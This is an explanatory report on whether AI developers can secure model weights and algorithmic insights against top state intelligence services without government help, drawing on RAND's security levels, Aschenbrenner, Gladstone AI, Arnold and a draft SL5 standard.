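# Can AI developers keep out the most capable state attackers without government help?

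## The attackers, the security levels and the kinds of government help

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They are known in the field as frontier labs, or simply AI developers. Making a leading model takes a great deal of money and expertise, but the finished model is a computer file that a thief can copy. Since 2023 developers, some of their former employees and several writers on national security have argued that, without government help, no private company can stop a top intelligence service that makes stealing a model its priority. Others reply that companies can manage alone, that nobody can stop such a service, that the drawbacks of trying would outweigh the benefits, or that a company that accepts the state's help will end up taking its orders.

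People who make the claim mean different things by it. Whether it is true depends on which attacker they mean, what that attacker wants to copy, how often the defence has to succeed, and what counts as "help". Most of the terms for these distinctions come from RAND, a US non-profit research organisation.

### What an attacker would want to steal

A trained model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. For a leading model, the file runs to terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that weights attract thieves because a model costs far more to train than to run. Training takes computing power, data and research on a large scale, and the report cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At early-2024 prices, running a finished model cost less than half a cent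 per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

A state that copied the weights would therefore have a working system almost at once, and the developer could no longer see or limit what the state did with it. Lisa Thiergart (2025) said in her talk *Security* that a thief can also remove the safety training a developer gives a model before release. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want US labs to have the option of top-level security. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

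A state might also steal algorithmic insights, which are the methods, findings and design know-how with which a developer trains a better model, or an equally good one with less computing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed halves three times in two years, so a state that was two years behind on methods and stole all of them could in principle get from its own chips what would otherwise take eight times as many. That is an upper limit, because many methods are published or rediscovered anyway, but it shows why a country short of advanced chips might prefer a rival's methods to its model.

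Stolen weights give a thief one model, whereas stolen insights help with every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training. A state that had stolen the technique before its inventors published it could have improved every model it went on to build. But it would have needed far more chips, data and engineers to do so than a thief needs to use stolen weights.

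A developer can keep weights on a few closely watched servers, and a file of several terabytes is hard to move unnoticed. Insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Experts at a May 2025 RAND workshop said the idea behind the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. They worried most about human intelligence, in which attackers recruit, pressure or sound out staff.

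### Five attackers, five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, by what they can bring to a single operation. Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that is meant to stop attackers in that category.

| Category | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
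| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months (an insider has fewer resources but real access) | Up to $1 million | SL3: can likely thwart these groups and insiders |
| OC4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4: can likely thwart most of these operations |
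| OC5 | Top state agency on one of its highest priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of these operations |

An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. An OC5 team also has skills years ahead of anything public, and infrastructure and access that its agency has built over decades. Its billion-dollar budget therefore understates its resources, because a state pays little extra to reuse tools it already owns.

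These figures are expert judgements, based on interviews with about thirty specialists from government, security firms and AI companies, who agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower categories. The frequency figure for OC4 has some public support, as the paper cites a *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. The levels also assume a foreign attacker working in secret, so they do not address the harder problem facing a developer whose own government wants its model and is willing to use state power at home.

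A developer could withstand a state's routine operations and still lose its model weights to one of the state's few highest-priority operations. "Secure against state hackers" may mean either SL4 or SL5, and the argument over government help is mostly about SL5. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no lab had published such a figure.

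### How often the defence must hold

A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the operations it faces, whereas the definition of SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. Even a developer that met every item on the SL5 list would have to expect that some priority operations might succeed.

How much that matters depends on the number of attempts. RAND rated how feasible each type of attack is for a single operation, and warned that the chance of at least one success rises as attempts multiply. If each operation succeeds with probability *p*, and a state makes *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a defence stops 95 operations in every 100, the chance of a theft is about 14 per cent over three attempts and about 40 per cent over ten. To keep the total risk below 10 per cent over three attempts, the defence would have to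 stop about 97 in every 100. An attacker who learns from each failure would have a higher chance of success than these figures suggest.

A developer needs far less security to make theft expensive and slow than to keep the chance of theft below 10%, but people with either goal might say they want the weights to be "secure".

The security level at which a developer needs government help also depends on what it is protecting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five levels to insights, and they write that one developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights. RAND's 2024 report said that developers would likely need outside assistance to reach level 5. For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some measures at levels 4 and 5 might be out of a company's reach without government involvement. Their claim is more tentative than RAND's,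 but it applies to a wider range of attackers, including those that strike a hundred times a year.

### Four forms of government help

Government help can range from a warning to a takeover. Its four main forms are information, services, facilities and control.

When the government helps by sharing information, officials tell the developer what foreign services or companies are trying to do, and the developer alone decides how to respond. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals-intelligence service), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a public advisory of this sort, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of the other model's ability without access to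 its weights. The agencies named six Chinese companies, described how they reached American models, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. Securing the weights file would not have stopped these companies, so the warning was more useful to developers than better protection of the weights would have been. When the information is classified, the people who receive it need security clearances, which are the government's permission to handle such material.

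When the government provides services, its staff do some of the security work themselves. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes an arrangement of this kind in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The NSA, the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA would stage mock attacks on important AI systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers cannot copy. Federal agencies would also design screening for staff with access to sensitive systems. The company would still own and run everything, but it would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly.

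Facilities are sites that the state clears, guards or owns. Nevo's example is an SL5 data centre that the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would build with private partners. The government would own it, and companies would help operate it, much as contractors do at the Energy Department's national laboratories. He thinks such a data centre is unlikely to be built without US government support.

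Control means that the state directs the developer's work or owns the company, which is nationalization. Some writers speak of "soft" nationalization when a government directs a privately owned company through contracts, orders or rules. An order that let officials decide who may work on a model would be a clear example. Facilities and control are hard to separate, since the owner of a data centre has a say in who enters it and what runs there.

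### Who has made the claim, and in what words

- September 2023: Anthropic released the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which, by AiNews's account, it accepted that stopping state-level attackers might be more than one company could do.
- May 2024: RAND's authors wrote that achieving all SL5 measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community".
- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that the security he had in mind "will only be possible with government help".
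- May 2025: Thiergart told a conference that SL5, unlike the levels below it, needs industry and government to work together.
- February 2026: Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy and, according to Blockchain News, cited RAND's conclusion about SL5.
- July 2026: Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that some of the strictest protections for insights might need government support.

RAND's claim is narrower than Aschenbrenner's, though their sentences look similar. RAND was writing about completing a specific list of measures for protecting weights, which is consistent with a developer putting many of them in place by itself. RAND also said "likely", and "assistance" could mean information, services or a shared facility, without any change in who runs the company. In mid-2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible", so it did not think government help would deliver it straight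 away.

Aschenbrenner was writing about protecting both weights and insights once developers approach artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. His word "only" means that no company could succeed alone. Within a few lines, he moves from government help to government control, or something close to it. He cites one unnamed security expert, who estimated that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its first priority. By the same expert's estimate, getting the odds down to single digits would require "more or less, a government project". Aschenbrenner's case for that degree of government involvement therefore rests on one person's estimate.

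Someone could therefore accept all of RAND's sentence and reject Aschenbrenner's. RAND and Aschenbrenner have similar views on attackers below OC5. Aschenbrenner thinks private companies could probably learn to resist ordinary economic espionage. RAND says that SL4 for weights would reduce convenience and productivity, but doesn't say that a company needs government help to reach it.

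## The view that only a government project could keep out a top state attacker

Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project starts from a forecast, in the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that AI will become the first priority of every foreign intelligence service once governments grasp what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do for military power. In June 2024 he thought China had probably not fully grasped this and was not yet making its most extreme efforts. When it did, he expected it to commit billions of dollars and thousands of staff, about the size of an OC5 operation, and possibly to launch special forces raids.

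He also argues that most people underrate what states can already do. His examples include the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government, tampering with Google's source code, and the infiltration of a nuclear weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection. Attackers did all this before anyone was racing for AGI. More recently, Russian hackers stole the emails of Microsoft executives. These cases show that a state can get inside large companies and guarded agencies, but they are weaker evidence that it could steal a model's weights, which are much larger than emails and which a developer can keep on far fewer machines.

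Aschenbrenner argues that private companies lack both the authority and the knowledge to do this alone. They cannot vet staff as a government can, or threaten them with prison for leaking secrets. Their data centres have no military-grade protection, and they know far less than the NSA about how states attack. He concedes that the government's own security record is imperfect and that, without a security clearance, he cannot fully describe what securing AGI would require. He still thinks only the state has the infrastructure and skill to protect secrets on which national defence depends.

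Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. A state that copied such a model could use it at once to develop its successors. The United States would lose its lead, and with it the months that a careful developer would want for safety work. Protecting such a model takes new hardware and differently designed data centres, and engineers would need several rounds of building and testing to get them right. Since Aschenbrenner thought AGI might be three or four years away, he wanted the work to start immediately.

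Aschenbrenner argued that algorithmic insights needed protection even sooner, because labs were already working out the methods that AGI would use. He predicted that the labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether he was right. The US agencies' distillation advisory of September 2026 does not settle the question, because a public notice would be unlikely to disclose secret thefts.

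Against an all-out Chinese effort he would want:

- data centres that have no connection to outside networks and that guards protect like the most secure military bases, including the centres that only run finished models
- better confidential computing, meaning hardware that keeps the weights encrypted and shielded while in use, and close scrutiny of every hardware supplier
- researchers who work only in the sealed rooms that the US government uses for its most sensitive secrets
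- security clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave
- strict limits on who knows what
- approval by several people before anyone runs code
- few outside software dependencies
- continual mock attacks by the NSA or a similar body

A company could immediately start requiring several approvals for each run of code. Isolated data centres and inspected hardware are expensive, but a rich company could in principle pay for them. No company can grant security clearances or order the NSA to test its security.

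### One expert's estimate

The unnamed security expert makes the most far-reaching claim in the chapter. The expert says China would probably still get the weights after a private crash programme, and that only "more or less" a government project would bring the odds down to single digits. If "probably" means better than even, the expert thought such a project would cut the risk by more than 40 percentage points.

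That is a very large effect to rest on one anonymous opinion. At least one specialist held this view in 2024, which is some evidence where hard data are secret, but outsiders cannot ask how the expert reached it. *Situational Awareness* does not explain whether the expert had experience attacking for a state or defending a company, or what the private crash programme would have included. The number of attempts also matters, since a 9 per cent risk in one operation becomes about 25 per cent over three. RAND's interviewees agreed less about attackers this strong, so a second expert might well have given a different answer.

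Even if the estimate is right, it compares only a company working alone with something like a state project. The expert gave no separate figure for a private company whose staff hold clearances, whose systems the NSA regularly tests with attacks and whose data centre the government guards. The expert may have meant "more or less" to cover that arrangement. If so, the estimate supports extensive government help but doesn't show whether the state should be in charge.

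### What Gladstone AI's investigators found

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a US firm that works on AI and national security, collected many more opinions. Their April 2025 report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), draws on twelve months of research and more than 100 interviews with former special forces and intelligence officers, lab researchers and executives, data centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a data centre with former special forces operators to look for weaknesses. Most of the people they quote are anonymous, and many passages in the public version are blacked out.

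Harris and Harris's best-known finding is that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. The evidence is mostly testimony. A former defence official with long counterintelligence experience gave them that assessment, and in an earlier inquiry lab insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing leading weights. They also cite public cases, such as the former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets, but the public version documents no particular theft of a leading model's weights. They recommend assuming that China already knows every algorithmic secret the labs hold, though they admit in a footnote that they have no specific information about which Chinese companies received them. That assumption is sensible for planning a defence but much less useful as proof that companies have lost to a top state attacker.

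A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone reach and extract the company's most valuable weights. He said managers knew about both and left them unfixed for months. On the data centre visit, the operators identified a physical attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could put a $2 billion site out of action for at least six months, and the site's security lead agreed about the repair time. The authors call the remedy fairly cheap.

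These are failures of attention, and a company that cared enough could correct them. Another former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris he guessed that the company's leaders understood the danger and didn't care, because falling behind would hurt them more than a reprimand for bad security. If he is right, much of the evidence against the labs shows that they are unwilling to defend themselves, not that they are unable to. A law with penalties might make them willing without giving the state any part in running a lab.

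Other parts of the report are about what companies are able to do. The authors think that some states may be able to read sensitive data, possibly including model weights, from the signals that computers give off. The standards for defending against this are classified, and a company cannot design against methods it doesn't know about. One security expert estimated that SL4, the level meant to stop most standard state operations, would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". A lab that started in April 2025 would therefore finish between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. The same expert thought SL5 would almost certainly need new buildings, and several teams studying whether existing data centres could be upgraded had reached the preliminary view that they could not.

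Sabotage is another reason the authors want the state involved. If an attacker wrecks a secure data centre, its owner must either stop work or move the model somewhere it is easier to steal. They argue that in a race, nobody can protect weights from theft without also protecting the building from destruction. They don't think defences can be perfect, but they want them to be good enough to show who attacked, so that the United States can threaten to retaliate, which no company can do credibly. They also want American agencies to disrupt foreign spying operations at their source.

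Their proposals include all four forms of government help. Agencies would brief labs regularly on threats and declassify useful warnings faster. The NSA would work on security with every leading lab, alongside private testers. New sites would be built far from cities, with American-made parts wherever possible. The government would pay for the security that investors have no reason to fund.

Harris and Harris disagree with Aschenbrenner about staff vetting. He presents clearances as something the state does better, but the specialists they consulted said the Top Secret process was too slow and missed much of the available information. They think a well-chosen private background-check firm could do a better job faster. They want an executive order that would certify the results and let labs hire and dismiss people based on them. They would also expand a scheme that lets US national laboratories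 employ foreign researchers, because a senior lab researcher estimated that well over half of the staff in his field were foreign-born. Requiring ordinary clearances might protect the secrets but exclude many of the people who produce them.

They also don't think the state should run the work. They thought the Department of Energy was the most likely owner of a national project, since it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear materials. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some inside government, doubted that officials could manage such fast-moving research from day to day. The authors settle on a public-private partnership in which labs would build the models and officials would supervise at a high level, with closer oversight of security, the control of AI systems and the chain of command.

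### Military rules for private labs

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, would also leave the labs in private hands. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, has written at length about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, so he is not an obvious advocate of more of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed that the law should require labs to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold replies that disclosure does not stop spies. He considers a lab working on advanced AGI more like a privately owned nuclear plant than a drug company.

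His remedy depends on how dangerous a model is:

- Low-risk models would stay unregulated apart from minimal disclosure.
- Models of intermediate risk would face compulsory transparency and safety tests, and the state would enforce secrecy for their weights and any new methods.
- High-risk models would need government-audited data centres and staff with federal clearances, and the law would treat both the models and the methods behind them as state secrets.

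A task force of lab executives, scientists and security officials would set the boundaries. The criteria would include how well a model makes strategic plans and whether it keeps its goals when someone tries to change them.

Arnold writes that a full Manhattan Project-style programme "may not be necessary". The nuclear comparison fits that conclusion, since a private company can own a reactor and still follow the state's security rules. But under his top tier, officials rather than the lab could decide who works on a model and what anybody may publish about it, which comes close to "soft" nationalization.

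Arnold contributes a design more than new evidence. He relies heavily on Harris and Harris for the claim that labs are open to foreign spies, and they credit Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of nationalizing AI research into mainstream security debate. Arnold also quotes a description of the labs as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" without naming the speaker. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen using the same words, in a remark where Andreessen says he is assuming that China has fully penetrated the labs. The three works agree about the danger partly because they draw on one another.

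### A Manhattan Project for speed

Harris and Harris also cite a recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the rivalry with China. They present it as part of a growing call for the government to help secure AI research, but the recommendation is about racing to acquire AGI. In the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), all twelve commissioners approved a list headed by a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and fund them. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order at the front of the queue in American defence procurement.

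Neither step protects anything from theft, and the recommendation does not mention model weights, spies or lab security. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would involve, commissioner Michael Kuiken said that the United States had to be the first mover and would do this through contracts with AI companies. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, gave the same reason in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, which proposed "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project so that America would win the AGI competition.

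Someone worried about theft could oppose the Commission's plan. Harris and Harris argue that the government must secure the labs before it speeds them up, because until then faster American progress helps China at least as much as it helps the United States. Government contracts could make theft harder if they demanded strong security, but the Commission did not ask for that.

The idea also faded from the Commission's public agenda. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens by recommending a new agency for export controls and sanctions. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, which summarises that year's priorities, mentions no AGI programme, although one item on advanced technology, including AI, is in a classified annex. The Commission's 2024 vote therefore lends political support to the idea of a state-backed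 AGI effort, but almost no support to the claim that only the state could keep a model safe.

### Does the state have to run it?

Even if companies lack important defences, it doesn't follow that the state must take over, and Aschenbrenner's own concessions make that harder to show. In *Situational Awareness* he notes that quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street keep their secrets, even though people tell him an hour's conversation could reveal enough to destroy a firm's advantage. He thinks AI labs could do the same, since perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough, and a company can vet, separate and closely monitor them. He believes these steps would probably be enough against ordinary economic espionage from China.

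Trading firms are an imperfect comparison because they mostly fear rivals that might hire their staff away, and a rival cannot threaten an employee's relatives or spend years placing an agent. But trading firms do show that private companies can keep secrets that fit in someone's head. According to Aschenbrenner, the problem starts when the attacker becomes strong enough, so the question is what a company would then need that it cannot get for itself.

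A government could supply most of those things from outside. Employees of private defence contractors already hold clearances, and the NSA can test a system that it doesn't own. Anyone who leaked a classified method could be prosecuted, whether they worked for the government or a company. Rules that applied to every lab would also address Aschenbrenner's point that no single company wants to accept a slowdown its competitors avoid. Government agencies can disrupt foreign spies without managing a lab.

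One reply is that all this help together would leave little for the company to decide. If officials choose who may enter, soldiers guard the site, the law makes the product a state secret and the NSA can demand repairs, the company is in practice part of a government project, even if it keeps its name. This may be all that the unnamed expert meant. People who fear nationalization would find little comfort in the company staying privately owned. Another reply, from Harris and Harris, is that somebody has to trade speed against security every day, and only a person who sees the classified intelligence can do that well. This is a good reason to put cleared officials close to the decisions, but it does not require them to direct the research.

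The government's ability to run such a project is also unproven. One of the Harrises' sources, a cyber operative who thought the government could build a fully secure AI cluster, called it a "mega-project" and knew of no ultra-secure project of that size. Showing that the state must be in charge would require evidence that a closely supervised private lab would do much worse against an OC5 operation than a state-run one. Apart from the one anonymous estimate, none of these authors offers any. Aschenbrenner himself writes that, as Chinese spying intensifies, the labs should adopt stricter measures "in cooperation with the government".

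## The view that companies can build the defences if government assists

Many people who doubt that a company could withstand an OC5 operation alone still do not want the state to run the company. They expect developers to build and own the defences, and they ask the government to supply what developers cannot get or will not pay for. Most of them start from RAND's 2024 study of model weights and its judgement that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. The study contains far more evidence about what attackers can do than about what a government would have to do.

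### Thirty-two interviews and 38 ways to steal a model

The study draws on interviews with 32 experts, as well as academic papers, government documents, security firms' reports and press coverage. Fourteen of the experts worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff, and four more had previously worked at such companies. Six were government specialists in information security, six were prominent security experts from industry, and two specialised in insider threats.

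They used these sources to list 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, break-ins and military takeover. They included a method if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that attackers had used it in secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later counted 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights.

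The interviewees then scored how feasible each method was for each of the five attacker categories, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They saw provisional scores, could object to them, and could debate them with one another in workshops. The final scores are rough averages that leave out any claim that a method was infeasible for a group that had already used it. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods.

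Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for hobbyists, criminals and insiders but higher for state agencies. A company that prepares only for criminals can ignore them. Each defence was placed at the lowest security level whose matching attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks. The levels were then adjusted with the experts to add backup layers.

This is decent evidence that states have methods that ordinary corporate security does not address. It is weaker evidence about whether a serious defence would hold, because most of the scores assume that the victim is an average technology company at SL1, not one that has done everything at SL4. The scores may also be too low, since many of the national security experts consulted for the paper said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

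The statement about help from the national security community has no comparable support. *Securing AI Model Weights* concentrates on what developers can do themselves and leaves government action outside its scope. Where it states the conclusion, it does not name the SL5 measures that would need the state, or explain why a company with enough money could not manage them. The conclusion is the judgement of people who had talked to many well-placed experts, which gives it some weight, but readers cannot check it as they can check the list of attacks.

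RAND also concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" in 2024. It thought nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard practice, and some of the tools on the SL5 list did not exist yet. The hardest copy of a model to protect was the one that answers customers, since it has to be reachable online. For that copy, RAND recommended new equipment modelled on hardware security modules, the sealed devices that banks and others use to guard encryption keys. The weights could then stay inside the device while it handled requests.

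### What SL5 asks of a company

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL5 has also done everything at the four levels below. SL4 alone includes hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store, confidential computing, occasional integrity tests for staff, and a security team that other departments cannot overrule. At SL5 RAND adds, among other things:

- a completely isolated network for stored weights, with rules strict enough that even authorised staff could not carry much data out
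- supervision of everyone who enters, more guards and rigorous inspection of devices
- formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that key hardware components behave as their designers intended
- software and hardware that the company makes itself or buys from an extremely reliable source
- personal protection for executives and for staff who handle sensitive material
- safeguards equivalent to those for Top Secret information
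- eight independent layers of security, where SL4 has four and SL3 has two
- acceptance of longer breakdowns, because engineers may not connect outside equipment to the isolated network to repair it

Nothing on the list obviously requires a state to do it. A rich company could hire the guards, isolate the network and tolerate the breakdowns. Formal verification depends mostly on chip designers. Only the Top Secret item is based on government rules, and the word "equivalent" suggests that a company could copy them without official approval.

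Developers more clearly need a state's help to find out whether the list has worked. Companies normally test their defences by paying specialists to break in. But commercial testers don't have a top agency's secret methods, and they cannot lawfully do much of what a foreign service would do to a company's staff and suppliers. A developer could complete every item and still have no good estimate of its chances against OC5. In that case, it might need a government's attackers to test its defences more than it needs government help to build them.

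### Where the experts parted

The interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed about whether the exercise made sense. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, including OC5, while others claimed that no system could be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation.

This view is right only if companies fall short on their own and government help would make up the difference. If SL3 is enough, developers can do the work themselves, since nothing at that level requires government help. If nothing stops OC5 attackers, assistance will not produce a secure model, although it might still help a developer notice a theft or a government punish one.

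RAND does not say how many experts held each view, and it cautions that those it consulted did not necessarily all support every conclusion in its study. It reports overwhelming agreement on two points, neither of which is about government. The experts agreed that modern, well-run security infrastructure matters a great deal, and that confidential computing is the strategic next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024. Companies and their suppliers can pursue both.

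Some of the disagreement probably comes from experts' unequal access to classified evidence. Opinions varied most about methods that few attackers use and academics seldom study, such as reading data from the signals that equipment gives off, and much of the evidence on these is classified. An expert who has seen such an operation could easily score it differently from one who has only read about it. The published account doesn't break down the answers by the experts' backgrounds, so this is a guess.

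The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They disagreed just as strongly about limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Supporters called these limits incredibly useful and said that legitimate users would hardly notice them. Opponents thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely harm legitimate use.

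A physical limit on outgoing data works the same way whether or not the company has vetted its staff well. If supporters of such limits are right, a developer could make up for some of its weakness against spies with engineering, and would need less help from the state. Few measures would matter more to how far a company could get alone, and by 2026 this one was central to the most detailed plan for reaching SL5.

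### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea of SL5 into a draft specification. It was written by members of the SL5 Task Force, whose technical side had grown to about 100 people by March 2026, including security engineers from frontier labs, government security specialists and data centre operators. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but note that this does not imply their endorsement. The aim is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

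Their main use case is a lab whose models are close to automating AI research. They expect the value of such models to come increasingly from the lab's own research and less from sales to customers. The network they design therefore has no connection to the outside world, which avoids the problem that RAND had left to future research. However, a developer could not sell online access to a model protected this way.

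Inside the isolated network, the weights are kept in smaller "weight enclaves", each within a single building. Staff may not experiment with code there, and only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed can run. Researchers work outside the enclaves and send requests in. The enclaves send back results, but hardware limits how much data can leave.

The limit works because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights. Suppose a model takes up five terabytes and the enclave lets out one megabyte a second. That is enough for well over 100,000 words of text each second, but a thief who took over the whole channel would need about 58 days to copy the weights. Under the standard, each lab sets its own limit. An OC5 team can work for years, so a 58-day delay mainly gives defenders time to notice the theft, and Thiergart and colleagues add monitoring of the traffic. They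 also acknowledge that the method fails if the legitimate output approaches the size of the model.

They are unusually open about the places where a private company may fall short:

| Part of the standard | What a company can do itself | What a government might add |
|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | Five tiers of checks and monitoring, with a private version of the US clearance questionnaire | Classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers |
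| Buildings | Follow the US intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms, with the company's own security chief certifying the result | Official accreditation |
| Links between sites | Two encryption devices from different suppliers, one behind the other | Devices that meet the NSA's own higher standard |
| Chips and other parts | Negotiate security features with chipmakers, inspect deliveries, use several suppliers | The Trusted Foundry programme of vetted manufacturers, for some components |
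| Incoming data | Quarantine, automatic screening and human review | Nothing specific; reliable detection of malicious data is an unsolved research problem |

Thiergart and colleagues doubt private security most on the vetting and monitoring of staff. They propose five tiers of vetting, which they call the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances. Anyone entering the most sensitive areas without an escort would need the top tier, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. But a company may use only the sources that the law opens to it, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much monitoring the laws of California and Illinois would allow. They leave open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5 and ask for evidence from organisations that have tried either private vetting or government clearances. The specialists whom Harris and Harris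 consulted thought a good private firm could do better than the government's own process.

Three of the possible government contributions could come through government contracts. Contractors as well as agencies can use the NSA's better encryption devices, companies that contract with the government can use the Trusted Foundry programme, and a classified contract is one suggested way to improve vetting. A developer might therefore obtain much of the missing help by becoming a government supplier, as defence firms have long done. Such contracts may come with conditions, but they are far from a state-run project.

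Other gaps would remain even if the government were eager to help. NVIDIA's Blackwell, a leading AI chip, relies on the computer's main processor for part of its protection, while the standard requires a chip that can protect data even when an attacker controls the rest of the machine. Commercial chipmakers also don't promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. Their ordinary customers accept this, so the market has not produced the chips SL5 needs. Changing a chip's design takes years, so Thiergart and colleagues want labs to press for the new features while the chips are still being designed.

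The paper also leaves open whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a leading state, even with several approved encryption devices in a row. If nobody can, labs would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks, which might rule out training one model across several distant data centres.

The draft proposes mostly services from government, namely vetting, accreditation and approved equipment, and no government ownership. The network is still a design, so the claim that it would thwart most OC5 operations will remain untested until a lab builds one and capable testers attack it.

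### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 study, later took up the question it had put out of scope. In the plan he wrote for IFP, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, he asks the government to develop much of what SL5 needs. Two White House bodies, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, would coordinate the agencies over two to three years. Besides the quarterly mock attacks and the government-owned data centre, the agencies would have these tasks:

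- **Software.** The NSA and CISA would pass on techniques for auditing the enormous codebases that leading labs depend on. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software without breaking it, and expand its work on formal verification.
- **Hardware.** DARPA and the National Science Foundation would fund chips and clusters that resist physical attack. The government would also release some of the anti-tamper technology that it has so far been reluctant to share.
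- **Supply chains.** The Commerce Department would map where AI hardware and software come from, down to components and shipping routes. Officials might then draw up lists of trusted suppliers or stockpile critical parts, much as the United States stockpiles oil.
- **People.** CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would handle the staff screening, which might need exceptions to employment law. Nevo cites the US nuclear regulator as a precedent.
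- **Intelligence.** The spy agencies would collect and share information on threats to AI systems, and speed up clearances for key people in industry.

After a feasibility study, the Defense or Energy Department would operate small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train large new ones from scratch. The pilots would handle sensitive government work and, in an emergency, house models found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale data centres would follow, which Nevo estimates would cost tens of billions of dollars. He gives no completion date for them, so the two to three years are better read as the length of the effort than as the time needed to finish an SL5 site.

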